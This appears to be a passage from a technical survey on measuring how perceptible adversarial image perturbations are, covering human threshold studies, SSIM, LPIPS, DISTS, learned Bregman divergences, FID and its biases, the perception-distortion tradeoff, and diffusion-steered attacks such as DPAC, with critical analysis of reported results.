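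In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) directly measured how much an image must change before people notice. They enrolled 68 experienced workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and kept the 42 who passed all the attention checks. Participants saw photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and used an arrow key to strengthen a change step by step until the picture looked just noticeably different. The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph, including two taken from real attacks.

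This design can rule out every Lp norm at once as a measure of how visible a change is. Two patterns that change the same number of colour values by the same amount have the same size in every Lp norm, so if any of these norms matched human perception, people would notice both patterns at the same strength. On the cat, the median participant noticed a change to 288 scattered red values at 62 grey levels, but noticed it at 37 when the 288 values lay around the eyes. On the panda, scattered changes to red alone became noticeable at 57.5 grey levels, compared with 31 when the same number of changes covered all three colours of fewer pixels.

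Some norms are still better approximations than others, and the best in this study was the rarely used 3-norm. On the cat image, participants began to notice a block of 8 by 12 pixels at 35 grey levels and a block of 101 by 101 pixels at 12. The sizes of these two just-noticeable changes differ by a factor of 3.5 in the L2 norm and 2.9 in the L-infinity norm, but only 1.6 in the 3-norm.

Wasserstein distance also failed to match the participants' thresholds. However, Sen and colleagues used a formula that moves mass along a line instead of across the two dimensions of a picture, so the result does not apply directly to the budgets of Wong and colleagues.

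Two smaller pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. In *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019), 20 students and researchers picked the five images closest to an original from up to 20 candidates. They largely agreed with one another, but their ranking differed from the ranking by L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) tested attacks that alter colours or textures. Its 598 Mechanical Turk workers saw an attacked photograph and its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for one attack and 43.3% for the other, where 50% would mean that they could not tell which was real. This task measures whether an image looks suspicious rather than whether the change is visible, since a car repainted from red to blue can look realistic and still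 be obviously different from the original.

### How SSIM, LPIPS and DISTS work

The structural similarity index (SSIM), which Zhou Wang and colleagues proposed in 2004, compares two images patch by patch. For each pair of patches it uses the mean brightnesses $\mu$ and $\mu'$, the variances $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$, and the covariance $\sigma_\times$:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}=\frac{2\mu\mu'+C_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_\times+C_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+C_2}.$$

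The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. The score for the whole image is the average over patches, and identical patches score 1. As an example, we use a striped patch with brightness $(0.4,0.6,0.4,0.6)$ and the common choices $C_1=0.0001$ and $C_2=0.0009$.

| Change | New patch | Largest pixel change | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brighten by 0.1 | $(0.5,0.7,0.5,0.7)$ | 0.1 | 0.98 |
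| Erase the stripes | $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Shift by one pixel | $(0.6,0.4,0.6,0.4)$ | 0.2 | −0.91 |

The first two changes have the same size in every Lp norm, but only the second destroys the pattern, and SSIM clearly distinguishes them. The shift gets the worst score, although the stripes look the same. Means and variances ignore where each pixel lies within the patch, but the covariance pairs each pixel with the one at the same position in the other image. Sharif and colleagues found an SSIM of only 0.36 between a picture of a horse and a slightly transformed copy. They also found that replacing the face in an actor's portrait with another actor's gave an SSIM of 0.95, higher than the 0.87 they got by adding noise to the original portrait.

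Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) compares the internal features of a neural network trained to classify images. Both images pass through the network. At layer $l$, each location $(h,w)$ has a list of feature values, one per channel, which LPIPS rescales to length one. Writing $\hat y$ and $\hat y'$ for the rescaled lists, $w_l$ for a set of channel weights and $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry, the distance is

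$$d_{\mathrm{LPIPS}}=\sum_l\frac1{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|w_l\odot(\hat y^l_{hw}-\hat y'^l_{hw})\big\|_2^2 .$$

Like a raw pixel distance, LPIPS compares two images position by position, but each position in a deep layer summarizes a large area of the image, so a small shift affects LPIPS less than it affects the pixel distance.

The weights come from human judgements that Richard Zhang and colleagues collected for their 2018 paper. People saw a reference image with two distorted versions and had to choose the version closer to the reference. A measure's score is the share of people who made the same choice. If 80% choose the first version, a measure that also chooses it scores 0.8, while a person scores $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$ on average, so a good measure can outscore an individual. The judgements only compare two distortions, both of which may be easy to see, so they don't determine the LPIPS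 value below which people see no difference.

Deep image structure and texture similarity (DISTS), which Keyan Ding and colleagues introduced in 2020, applies an SSIM-like formula to network features. For each feature map $j$ in layer $l$, it takes means, variances and the covariance over the whole map:

$$d_{\mathrm{DISTS}}=1-\sum_{l,j}\Big[\alpha_{lj}\frac{2\mu\mu'+c_1}{\mu^2+\mu'^2+c_1}+\beta_{lj}\frac{2\sigma_{\times}+c_2}{\sigma^2+\sigma'^2+c_2}\Big].$$

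The primes mark the second image, $\sigma_\times$ is the covariance between the two maps, and the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ add up to one. The first term compares only averages, so two photographs of the same lawn can score as similar even if no blade of grass is in the same place. The second term again compares the maps position by position. DISTS relies more on statistics and less on matching positions than the other two measures.

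### LPIPS as an attack budget

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, replaced the Lp norm in the threat model with a version of LPIPS that has no learned weights. They join all the rescaled features into one vector $\phi(x)$, divide each layer by the square root of its number of locations, and require

$$d(x,\tilde x)=\|\phi(\tilde x)-\phi(x)\|_2\le\epsilon.$$

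This is the square root of the LPIPS formula with all weights set to one, so a budget of 0.5 here corresponds to 0.25 under that formula.

They built two attacks for this budget, the first of which is a form of PGD. For a small change $\delta$, the distance is about $\|J\delta\|_2$, where $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $\phi$, and the step that raises the loss fastest points along $(J^\top J)^{-1}\nabla\ell$. The best small attack under a KL budget has the same form, with the Fisher information in place of $J^\top J$. The second attack subtracts the penalty $\lambda\max(0,d-\epsilon)$ from the loss. The penalty is zero inside the budget, and the attack adjusts $\lambda$ until the result is within it.

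The penalty attack reduced the most robust ImageNet-100 classifier in the study to 2.4% accuracy. Training against a faster version of it also made the network more robust to attacks not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues counted an image as safe only if the network withstood all five attacks: L2, L-infinity, small spatial distortions, recolouring and changes to the JPEG compression. Their network withstood all five on 32.5% of ImageNet-100 images, compared with 12.3% after L2 training and 0.5% after L-infinity training.

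To test LPIPS as a perturbation budget, they asked Mechanical Turk workers how perceptible seven kinds of attack were, each at three strengths. LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the workers' judgements. That is much better support than anyone has produced for an Lp norm. But LPIPS can correlate highly with human judgements across attacks of very different strengths and still be badly wrong on individual images, which an attacker will look for.

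### Attacks on the measure

LPIPS uses a neural network, so it is itself open to attack. It can assign a large distance to an invisible change or a small distance to an obvious one. The second error is the dangerous one when LPIPS sets the limit on a perturbation, because a visible attack can stay within that limit.

Sen and colleagues found the first error in a related measure, the L2 distance between the last-layer features of the Inception V3 network. They calculated this distance for the images that participants had marked as just noticeably different from the macaw. The median was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation, although the two changes were equally noticeable to people. Kettunen and colleagues showed in 2019 that attacks aimed at LPIPS can distort its scores too. They proposed E-LPIPS, which averages LPIPS over random transformations applied to both images,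 and reported that it was harder to fool and predicted human judgements as well as LPIPS did.

In an undated study, the German organization appliedAI examined whether the problem also arises when the attack has a different target. If it does, LPIPS cannot fairly rank Wasserstein and Lp attacks, which have no common budget. appliedAI attacked a VGG-16 classifier on photographs from ten ImageNet classes, using L-infinity PGD and two Wasserstein attacks, one by Wu and colleagues and one by Hu and colleagues. It set the budgets so that each attack succeeded about 99% of the time.

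For comparison, the researchers took perturbations made for some images and added them to others. These borrowed perturbations change pixels by similar amounts but rarely fool the classifier, whose error rate on them was 7.2% for PGD. The researchers reasoned that if LPIPS measured only visibility, it should give original and borrowed perturbations similar scores.

When LPIPS was computed from VGG-16, the network under attack, real PGD perturbations scored higher than borrowed ones, with a Wasserstein distance of 0.181 between the two sets of scores. With AlexNet the distance fell to 0.005, so for PGD the problem mostly disappears when LPIPS uses a different network from the one under attack. For the Wasserstein attacks, the gap remained with every network. appliedAI concluded that LPIPS cannot be used to compare these attacks with others and that surveys of people are still necessary.

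The experiment supports caution, but the comparison is weaker for Wasserstein attacks than for PGD. A Wasserstein perturbation moves brightness within one particular image, so its changes no longer fit when it is pasted onto another. The pasted perturbation may then really be easier or harder to see, a possibility noted in a footnote to the study. Some of the study's pictures also suggest that LPIPS scores tracked visibility. The scores for one Wasserstein attack fell into two clusters. Images in the lower cluster were almost indistinguishable from the originals, while those in the upper cluster had very noticeable perturbations. The study therefore leaves open how much of the gap comes from distorted LPIPS scores and how much from a real difference in appearance.

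### Learned Bregman divergences

LPIPS is a Euclidean distance in a space of features. Leghettas and Püschel, in *Learning Bregman Divergences with Application to Robustness*, presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, instead learned a divergence on the pixels themselves. A Bregman divergence starts from a strictly convex function $h$ and measures how far $h$ rises above its tangent at $x$:

$$D_h(x'\,\|\,x)=h(x')-h(x)-\nabla h(x)^\top(x'-x).$$

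The Bregman divergence defined by a strictly convex function $h$ is never negative and is zero only when the two points coincide, but it is usually not symmetric. Choosing $h(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|^2$ gives half the squared Euclidean distance. For probability distributions, $h(p)=\sum_ip_i\log p_i$ gives KL divergence.

Leghettas and Püschel use a neural network as $h$, with an architecture that keeps its output convex in the input. In their first experiments, they trained it so that a corrupted image, such as one with reduced contrast, had a smaller divergence from the original than 63 noisy copies did. On CIFAR-10 test images, severe contrast changes then had an average divergence of 3.8 from the original, compared with 8,385 for noise of the same Euclidean length.

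These divergences measure how harmless a change is, not how visible it is. In one test, noise with 2.5% of the Euclidean length of a severe corruption had four times the corruption's divergence. If the corruption has a length of 10, the noise changes each colour value by about one grey level, which nobody would notice, but the corruption is easy to see.

To get closer to perception, Leghettas and Püschel trained another divergence on the forced-choice judgements behind LPIPS. It agreed with people more often than LPIPS did in five of the six categories of distortion. For traditional distortions, such as changes of saturation, it agreed in 63.7% of cases and LPIPS in 51.4%. But they had trained this LPIPS without the usual ImageNet pre-training, to match their own method, and 51.4% is barely above chance. The result shows that a convex function of pixels can learn something about perceived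 similarity, but not that the method is better than the pre-trained LPIPS that people use.

They also used their divergences for adversarial training. In one test, they trained a new divergence to place distorted images from the forced-choice dataset closer to the originals than noisy copies, as in the first experiments. Adversarial training with this divergence gave 77.7% accuracy on low-contrast images, compared with about 63% for training with L2 or LPIPS. Ordinary training without any attack gave 78.1%, so on these images the new method mainly avoided the loss of accuracy that the other two caused. On blurred images, it improved accuracy to 87.1%, from 78.9% with ordinary training.

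### Reporting several measures

If an attacker can exploit the weaknesses of one measure, an obvious response is to report many. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) reports nine. Six compare the attacked image with the clean one, including LPIPS, DISTS and MS-SSIM, a version of SSIM computed at several resolutions. Two score the attacked image on its own, and the ninth, FID, compares sets of images.

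They study transfer attacks, which an attacker develops on one network and uses against others. The table gives results for four existing attacks on 1,000 photographs, all with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. NIQE, one of the two measures that don't need the original image, scores how far an image's statistics depart from those of natural photographs. Higher is better for MS-SSIM, and lower is better for the other three measures.

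| Attack | Success | MS-SSIM | LPIPS | DISTS | NIQE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 32.0% | 0.953 | 0.155 | 0.172 | 8.29 |
| MI-FGSM | 42.9% | 0.923 | 0.289 | 0.215 | 13.08 |
| GRA | 74.7% | 0.902 | 0.262 | 0.240 | 7.88 |
| OPS | 96.1% | 0.879 | 0.293 | 0.276 | 6.75 |

PGD is the least visible of the four attacks when measured by LPIPS, and OPS is the most visible, but OPS scores better than PGD on NIQE. GRA scores better than MI-FGSM on LPIPS but worse on MS-SSIM and DISTS. Someone who reported only one measure could choose the one that favoured their attack.

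Dai and colleagues argue that comparing attacks at equal budgets is misleading, because a stronger attack needs a smaller budget to reach the same success rate. When they lowered the budgets until the attacks succeeded equally often, the stronger attacks scored better than PGD on the measures they plotted. They also added a penalty on the largest change to any colour value. Across seven attacks and nine measures, this improved 62 of the 63 scores at the same budget. These consistent gains are better evidence than a gain on LPIPS alone, though the measures are not independent, since LPIPS and DISTS both rely on the features of image classifiers.

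Combining measures does not remove their errors. Sharif and colleagues point out that if each of several conditions excludes some images that look the same as the original, requiring all of them excludes those images too. A strict combined limit lets fewer visible changes through but rejects more invisible ones. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their measures do not match human perception and name studies with people as the next step.

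A second paper from October 2026, *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026), states the limits of such scores more exactly. It studies attacks with an L1 budget, which can use the whole budget on a few large changes, and adds a cap on the change to each colour value. On ImageNet, a cap of 4 grey levels kept 95% of one attack's successes and cut its median LPIPS by 68% and its median DISTS by 62%. For another attack with a cap of 8 grey levels, the reductions were 38% and 33%. Shirian and colleagues write that a lower score supports a claim of lower measured distortion, but not of "human imperceptibility, visibility thresholds, or perceptual preference".

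In Sen and colleagues' thresholds for the two blocks on the cat, the just-noticeable changes summed to about 10,000 grey levels for the small block and 367,000 for the large one. People can tolerate a much larger L1 change when it is spread out, which agrees with the LPIPS scores. But the L1 budget in the ImageNet experiment was 20 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, or 5,100 grey levels in total. On the panda, the median participant noticed scattered dots only at a total of 8,928. The comparison is rough because the images differ in size and the uncapped attack makes some much larger single changes. Still, many of the uncapped perturbations may already have been hard to see. If so, lowering their LPIPS by two thirds made no difference to a viewer.

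### The ideal observer and the person

The limits on detection describe an ideal observer who knows both distributions exactly. A person who sees only the image cannot do better and may do much worse. In the earlier example, an attacker brightened a noisy grey image of 28 by 28 pixels by 0.03, and an observer who knew both candidate images could identify the right one 95% of the time. The change is about 8 grey levels, while the noise has a standard deviation of 64. To match that observer, a person would have to average the brightness of all 784 pixels very precisely, and someone who had never seen the original would not know what average to expect.

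Even a total variation of zero hides an attack only from someone who doesn't have the original image. Suppose half the photographs in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and an attacker replaces each cat photograph with a random dog photograph and each dog photograph with a random cat photograph. The distribution of photographs is unchanged, so no single picture looks suspicious, but anyone who can compare a picture with its original will see the change at once.

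A simple model connects the two kinds of measure. Suppose a person's visual system turns an image $x$ into features $\phi(x)$ and adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each feature. If $d$ is the distance between the features of two images, the earlier Gaussian formulas give a KL divergence of $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$ and a best possible accuracy of $\Phi(d/(2\sigma))$.

With the features that Laidlaw and colleagues use, $d$ equals their perceptual distance. Under this model, limiting that distance is equivalent to limiting the KL divergence for an observer with noisy vision. The observer would reach 75% accuracy at $d=1.35\sigma$ for every kind of change.

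The macaw results contradict the model for the last-layer features of Inception V3, since no single $\sigma$ fits just-noticeable distances of both 1.8 and 13.6. Sen and colleagues did not test LPIPS, which uses several layers and may do better.

The model also assumes that the observer knows both images and only has to decide which one is present. Participants in the study by Sen and colleagues were nearly in that position, because they could flip back to the original at any time. Someone checking photographs at work usually sees one image, briefly, and can compare it only with a general idea of how such photographs look. A measure such as NIQE, which needs no original, is closer to that task than SSIM, LPIPS or DISTS.

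## Similarity between sets of images

Attack papers often compare two sets of images, most commonly with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), to approximate the judgement of someone who never sees the original. Each set represents a distribution, and each image is one draw from that distribution.

### How FID works

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID to score image generators. The calculation passes every image through Inception, a network trained to classify photographs, and keeps 2,048 feature values from a late layer. It then fits a Gaussian to each set's features, using their mean and covariance, and computes the squared 2-Wasserstein distance between the two Gaussians.

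Suppose there is only one feature, with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 on clean images, and mean 2.5 and standard deviation 1.2 on attacked ones. The FID is then $0.5^2+0.2^2=0.29$.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging images in stages with noise, blur, black rectangles and swirls. They also mixed ImageNet photographs into a set of faces. In every test, FID rose steadily with the amount of damage.

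### Faults and replacements

FID is only a lower bound on the squared Wasserstein distance between the two sets' features. It is zero whenever the features have the same mean and covariance, even if their distributions differ in other ways.

Small samples inflate the FID. Suppose the clean and attacked distributions are identical, with $d$ independent features of unit variance. If we know the clean distribution exactly but estimate the attacked one from $n$ images, errors in the estimated covariance alone add about $d^2/(4n)$ to the FID. With 2,048 features and 50,000 images, the estimated FID is about 21 instead of zero. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance*, prove that the worst-case bias grows in proportion to $d^2/n$ for Gaussian features. They also cite an earlier 2,048-dimensional example in which estimates from 50,000 samples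 consistently rank two distributions in the wrong order.

Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, showed that FID's bias depends on the model as well as the number of images, so one model can score better than another merely because its bias is smaller, even when both are evaluated on the same number of images. Their remedy, FID∞, computes FID at several sample sizes and extrapolates to an infinite sample. If 10,000 images give an FID of 13 and 20,000 give 11.5, and the bias is proportional to $1/n$, the corrected value is $2\times11.5-13=10$.

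Chen and colleagues remove further terms of the bias. They tested their estimators on seven image generators, using estimates from 300,000 images as the reference. At 50,000 images, one of their two new estimators had the lowest average error for every feature network they tried. One of the two was as accurate with 10,000 images as FID∞ was with 50,000.

The bias matters most in comparisons between an attacker's newly generated images and unrelated photographs. If the attacked set is an altered copy of the clean set, the two share much of their sampling error, which cancels. For example, if the attack adds the same vector to every feature vector, even a small sample gives the exact FID.

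The score also depends on the feature network. Doubling all the features quadruples the FID, so values from different networks are not comparable. The network's training classes also affect the score. Tuomas Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that matching how often Inception's top classes occur in the two sets can lower FID without improving the images. Many researchers therefore also report distances computed from DINOv2, a network trained without labels, or CLIP, which is trained to match images with captions. Others replace the Gaussian formula with the maximum mean discrepancy, the statistic Grosse and colleagues used to detect adversarial batches. It doesn't assume Gaussian features and has an unbiased estimator. The kernel inception distance applies it to Inception features, and CMMD, which Sadeep Jayasumana and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies it to CLIP features.

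### Close sets with distant pairs

Shuffling a set of images leaves the FID between the original and shuffled sets at zero, just as the earlier swap of cat and dog photographs left total variation at zero. Suppose three images have feature values 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker replaces them with images whose values are 2, 3 and 1, respectively. Both sets have the same mean and variance, so the FID is zero, but the mean squared difference between the original images and their replacements is $(1+1+4)/3=2$.

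If an attack moves no image's features by more than $r$, the FID between the original and altered sets is at most $r^2$. This is because pairing each image with its altered version is a valid transport plan, so FID is at most the mean squared feature distance between each image and its altered version. Total variation, however, can reach its maximum of 1 even if every image changes by only one grey level.

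A few drastic changes to a large set of images can also have little effect on the divergence. If an attacker alters 1% of a dataset, total variation is at most 0.01, whatever the altered images look like. FID depends on the size of the change, but only through the mean and covariance of the image features. Suppose one feature has mean 0 and variance 1, and the attacker raises it by 10 in a random 1% of the images. The mean rises to 0.1 and the standard deviation to 1.41, so the FID is 0.18. Raising the feature by 100 instead gives an FID of 82, while total variation is still at most 0.01.

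A small total variation is meaningful when the concern is how often a random viewer sees an altered image, but it does not protect the owner of a particular image. For example, a hospital could receive another patient's scan in place of the right one and make a wrong diagnosis, even though the scan is natural.

### The perception-distortion theorem

Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, proved that these two kinds of closeness can conflict. Their setting is image restoration: an algorithm receives a noisy or blurred version $Y$ of an image $X$ and returns an estimate $\hat X$. The distortion is the average of some measure $\Delta(X,\hat X)$ over pairs. Perceptual quality depends on a divergence $d$ between the distribution of restored images and that of natural ones. The best quality available at distortion $D$ is

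$$P(D)=\min\ d(p_X,p_{\hat X})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[\Delta(X,\hat X)]\le D,$$

where the minimum is over all restoration methods, including random ones. The theorem states that $P(D)$ never increases with $D$, for any distortion measure, and that it is convex if $d$ is convex in its second argument, as every f-divergence is.

Loosening the limit on distortion can't make the best quality worse, because every method that met the tighter limit still meets the looser one. The proof of convexity uses an algorithm that tosses a coin to choose between two methods. Its distortion is the average of theirs, and its output distribution is a mixture of theirs, whose divergence is at most the average of their divergences.

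This alone does not rule out a method that is best in both respects. Blau and Michaeli therefore also prove that if the degradation loses information and the least-distorted estimate is unique, an arbitrarily small change in the image distribution can stop the estimates from following the natural distribution. One of their demonstrations uses images of handwritten digits mixed with blank images, which make up about one in eleven. Minimizing squared error gives a blurred average of the plausible digits. Choosing the most probable image avoids the blur but returns blanks more often as the noise increases.

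A Gaussian example gives the size of the conflict. Suppose $X$ has variance 1 and the noise also has variance 1. The estimate with the least squared error is $Y/2$, with an error of 0.5, but its standard deviation is only 0.71. Using $Y/\sqrt2$ restores the standard deviation to 1 and raises the error to 0.586. For squared error and the 2-Wasserstein distance, the whole curve has a closed form, which *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) restates from work of 2021:

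$$D(P)=D^*+\big(\max\{P^*-P,0\}\big)^2.$$

Here $D^*$ is the least possible error, and $P^*$ is the Wasserstein distance between the natural images and the outputs of the estimator that achieves that error. In the example $P^*=0.293$, so perfect perceptual quality raises the error above $D^*$ by $0.293^2=0.086$, as calculated.

Perfect quality never requires more than twice the minimum squared error. An algorithm can achieve it by drawing a random image from all those that could have produced $Y$, weighted by their probability. Given $Y$, the original and this draw are independent samples from the same distribution, so their mean squared difference is twice the variance. Blau and Michaeli also compared 16 algorithms that enlarge photographs fourfold. None had both the lowest distortion and the best NIQE score, and among the algorithms with the best combinations of the two, those that did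 better on one did worse on the other. *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) cites extensions of the tradeoff to compression and classification.

The theorem applies to a defender who tries to clean an attacked image without seeing the original, because making the reconstruction look natural may reduce its average accuracy. It does not apply directly to an attacker who has the original image, because returning that image unchanged gives zero distortion and outputs distributed exactly like natural images.

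The attacker's need to fool the classifier puts closeness to the original image in conflict with naturalness. An image covered in faint speckle may be close to the original but unlike any photograph. A real photograph of another class is natural but far from the original, and the classifier is right to label it differently. A limit on how unnatural an image can be therefore needs a further condition that preserves the true class.

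### Steering a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it over many small steps. At each step it follows the score, the direction in which the probability density of images rises fastest. An attacker can add a push that makes a classifier misread the result. The attacked image has no original, so Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *DPAC*, compare the distribution of steered sampling paths, $\mathcal P^u$, with the distribution of ordinary ones, $\mathcal P^0$. If $g_t$ is the size of the noise at time $t$ and the attacker adds the drift $g_tu_t$, then

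$$\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal P^u\,\|\,\mathcal P^0)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\int_0^1\|u_t\|^2\,dt.$$

The right side is the control energy. The identity follows from the KL formula for Gaussians with equal covariance. Over a short time $h$, the model adds noise of variance $g_t^2h$ and the attacker shifts the mean by $g_tu_th$. The KL divergence of that step is $\|g_tu_th\|^2/(2g_t^2h)=\tfrac12\|u_t\|^2h$, and summing over the steps gives the integral.

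Since the final image is a function of the path, its KL divergence cannot exceed that of the whole path. Lee and colleagues then assume that ordinary images satisfy Talagrand's inequality with a constant $C$, and that the feature network stretches any change by at most a factor $L$. This gives

$$\sqrt{\mathrm{FID}}\ \le\ L\sqrt{2C\;\mathrm{KL}(\mathcal P^u\,\|\,\mathcal P^0)}+\varepsilon,$$

where FID compares steered images with ordinary generated ones. They include $\varepsilon$ for features that are not Gaussian, but it is unnecessary, because FID never exceeds the squared Wasserstein distance between the features.

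The bound can be exact or very loose, depending on the steering. Take a single value that starts at 0 and receives Gaussian noise with a total variance of 1. A constant push of $u=1$ has a path divergence of 0.5 and shifts the final distribution by 1, the largest Wasserstein distance that Talagrand's inequality allows with $C=1$. If the attacker reverses the push halfway through, the path divergence is still 0.5, but the final distribution is the same as with no push.

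For real images, $C$ may be enormous. Suppose the images fall into two equally common groups a distance $a$ apart, with nothing in between. Moving a small share $s$ of the probability from one group to the other gives a KL divergence of about $2s^2$ but a squared Wasserstein distance of $sa^2$. The ratio of the second to the first grows without limit as $s$ shrinks, so no finite $C$ works. Adding noise fills the gap and makes $C$ finite, though possibly still very large. The factor $L$ may also be large, since small changes in pixels can move a network's features a long way, which is why adversarial examples exist. Lee and colleagues give no values for $C$ or $L$, so the bound does not predict a particular FID.

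### The tangential rule

Lee and colleagues split the steering into a part parallel to the score and a part that follows surfaces of equal density. They argue that, among directions with the same effect on the classifier, the second part costs the least KL divergence. DPAC therefore removes the component along the score $s$ from the classifier's gradient $w$:

$$u=w-\frac{\langle w,s\rangle}{\langle s,s\rangle}\,s.$$

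The proof does not support that claim, because it requires the steering to preserve the density. Without this requirement, following the whole gradient takes the least energy for a given first-order gain. In the main experiment, the part of the gradient that DPAC keeps has about 34% of the gradient's squared length, so steering along that part alone would need about three times as much energy for the same gain.

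The condition causes a more serious problem. If the steering leaves the distribution of images exactly unchanged, the share that the classifier assigns to the target class cannot change either. The same is true to first order. Lee and colleagues write the gradient as $g_t\nabla\psi$, where $\psi$ is the expected final value of the attacker's objective. For any steering $v$ that preserves the density $p$, integration by parts gives

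$$\int p\,\langle\nabla\psi,v\rangle\,dx=-\int\psi\,\nabla\!\cdot(pv)\,dx=0.$$

The exact density-preserving projection of their gradient is therefore zero. DPAC can work as an attack because its practical rule is weaker. It only requires each image to move along a surface of equal density, so images can still gather in the part of the surface that the classifier assigns to the target class.

### What the DPAC experiments measured

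The experiments used a diffusion model trained on ImageNet and steered it during the last 40 of 200 steps. The model generated 13 images for each of 100 classes, and the target was always the next class in the list. AdvDiff, the baseline, steers along the whole gradient.

| Strength | AdvDiff success | AdvDiff FID | AdvDiff energy | DPAC success | DPAC FID | DPAC energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
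| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.38 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 40 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 160 | 100% | 33.90 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 338 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 4,000 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350 |

At a strength of 10, DPAC clearly damages the images less than AdvDiff, but an attacker has no reason to use that strength because both methods already succeed on nearly every image at a strength of 1. At roughly equal success, 97.1% for AdvDiff and 97.9% for DPAC, DPAC's FID is lower by 0.8, but its reported energy is higher (13.5 against 10), although the abstract claims that both are lower at matched success.

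The energy figures also don't measure the path divergence. AdvDiff's energy is exactly 40 times the squared strength in every row, so it depends only on the number of steered steps and the strength. Lee and colleagues calculate energy before rescaling each push to a fixed length. After rescaling, both methods' pushes are the same size at the same strength, and the reported two-thirds reduction in energy disappears. They acknowledge that their sampler breaks the identity between energy and KL divergence, and describe the energy as a proxy. Even as a proxy, it predicts FID poorly at low strengths: AdvDiff's FID fell slightly while its energy rose from 10 to 160.

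In a repeat with three random seeds, 50 steps and a strength of 7, DPAC had an FID of $35.26\pm0.50$ and AdvDiff had an FID of $35.70\pm0.54$, with the same success rate. These intervals overlap, but the methods shared their random noise, so an interval for the difference could be narrower. The paper does not give one.

Steering only along the score succeeded 3.5% of the time and raised FID to 58. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gradient's component along the score contributes nothing to the attack. This is odd because that component accounts for two thirds of the gradient's squared length and should, to first order, be the more effective. Later denoising steps may undo steering in this direction.

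All these FID values come from 1,300 images. A covariance matrix fitted to 1,300 points in 2,048 dimensions has no variance in at least 749 directions, so sampling error may account for much of an FID near 34. Lee and colleagues accept that the sample is too small for reliable absolute values and rely on comparing the methods.

A low FID also cannot show that the images still depict the requested class. If unsteered images for a class receive the target label 0.1% of the time, a success rate of 97.9% implies a total variation of at least 0.978 between steered and unsteered images of that class, and a KL divergence of at least 6.7. The FID is computed over all 100 classes together, so it can stay low despite such a change. Suppose the model produced a perfect image of a great white shark when asked for a goldfish, and likewise replaced each of the other classes with the next one. The success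 rate would be near 100% and the FID would be low, yet the classifier would have made no mistakes. The experiments did not test whether people still saw the requested class.

### Attacks on a concept

Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Adversarial Attack*, address this by requiring the attacked image to show a particular object, such as one individual dog. They start from the ordinary penalty attack, which finds an image $x$ that minimizes $D(x_0,x)+c\,f(x,y)$, where $x_0$ is the original and $f$ is low when the classifier gives the target label $y$. Instead of looking for one best image, they draw samples from

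$$p_{\text{adv}}(x)\ \propto\ e^{-c\,f(x,y)}\;e^{-D(x_0,x)}.$$

The first factor, the victim distribution, gives higher probability to images that fool the classifier. The second, the distance distribution, gives higher probability to images near the original, $x_0$. With squared Euclidean distance, the distance distribution is a Gaussian centred on $x_0$. Zhang and colleagues replace this Gaussian with a diffusion model fitted to a set of pictures of the same object in different poses and places. If the set contains only one picture, the method reduces to the single-image attack.

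A broader distance distribution gives the attacker better compromises. Suppose the victim distribution is $N(5,1)$ and the distance distribution is centred on 0. If the distance distribution has a standard deviation of 0.5, the product of the two is centred on 1, which is two of those standard deviations from the original and still far from 5. If its standard deviation is 3, the product is centred on 4.5, which is only 1.5 standard deviations from the original.

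Zhang and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the victim distribution to a Gaussian distance distribution falls as the Gaussian widens, up to a limit. In the example, it drops from 50.8 to 2.0. In their experiment, the estimated divergence was lower for all 26 objects tested, on average over 30 target classes, though for four of the objects the spread across target classes was larger than the average reduction. The theorem does not explain this result, because the experiment estimates the divergence in the other order, with the distance distribution first. In the example, that divergence rises from 12.8 to 15.4 as the Gaussian widens.

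For each object, they used 30 pictures from an image generator that they had adapted to five or six real photographs. They then attacked a ResNet-50 classifier by drawing ten candidate images for each combination of object and target class and keeping the best. If several succeeded, the cautious version of the attack kept the one with the lowest probability for the target class, and the aggressive version the one with the highest.

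| Attack | Success on ResNet-50 | People who saw the same item | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 75.8% | 0.809 |
| Single image, same method | 59.2% | 80.4% | 0.858 |
| Concept, cautious | 97.8% | 96.5% | 0.828 |
| Concept, aggressive | 97.8% | 88.1% | 0.804 |

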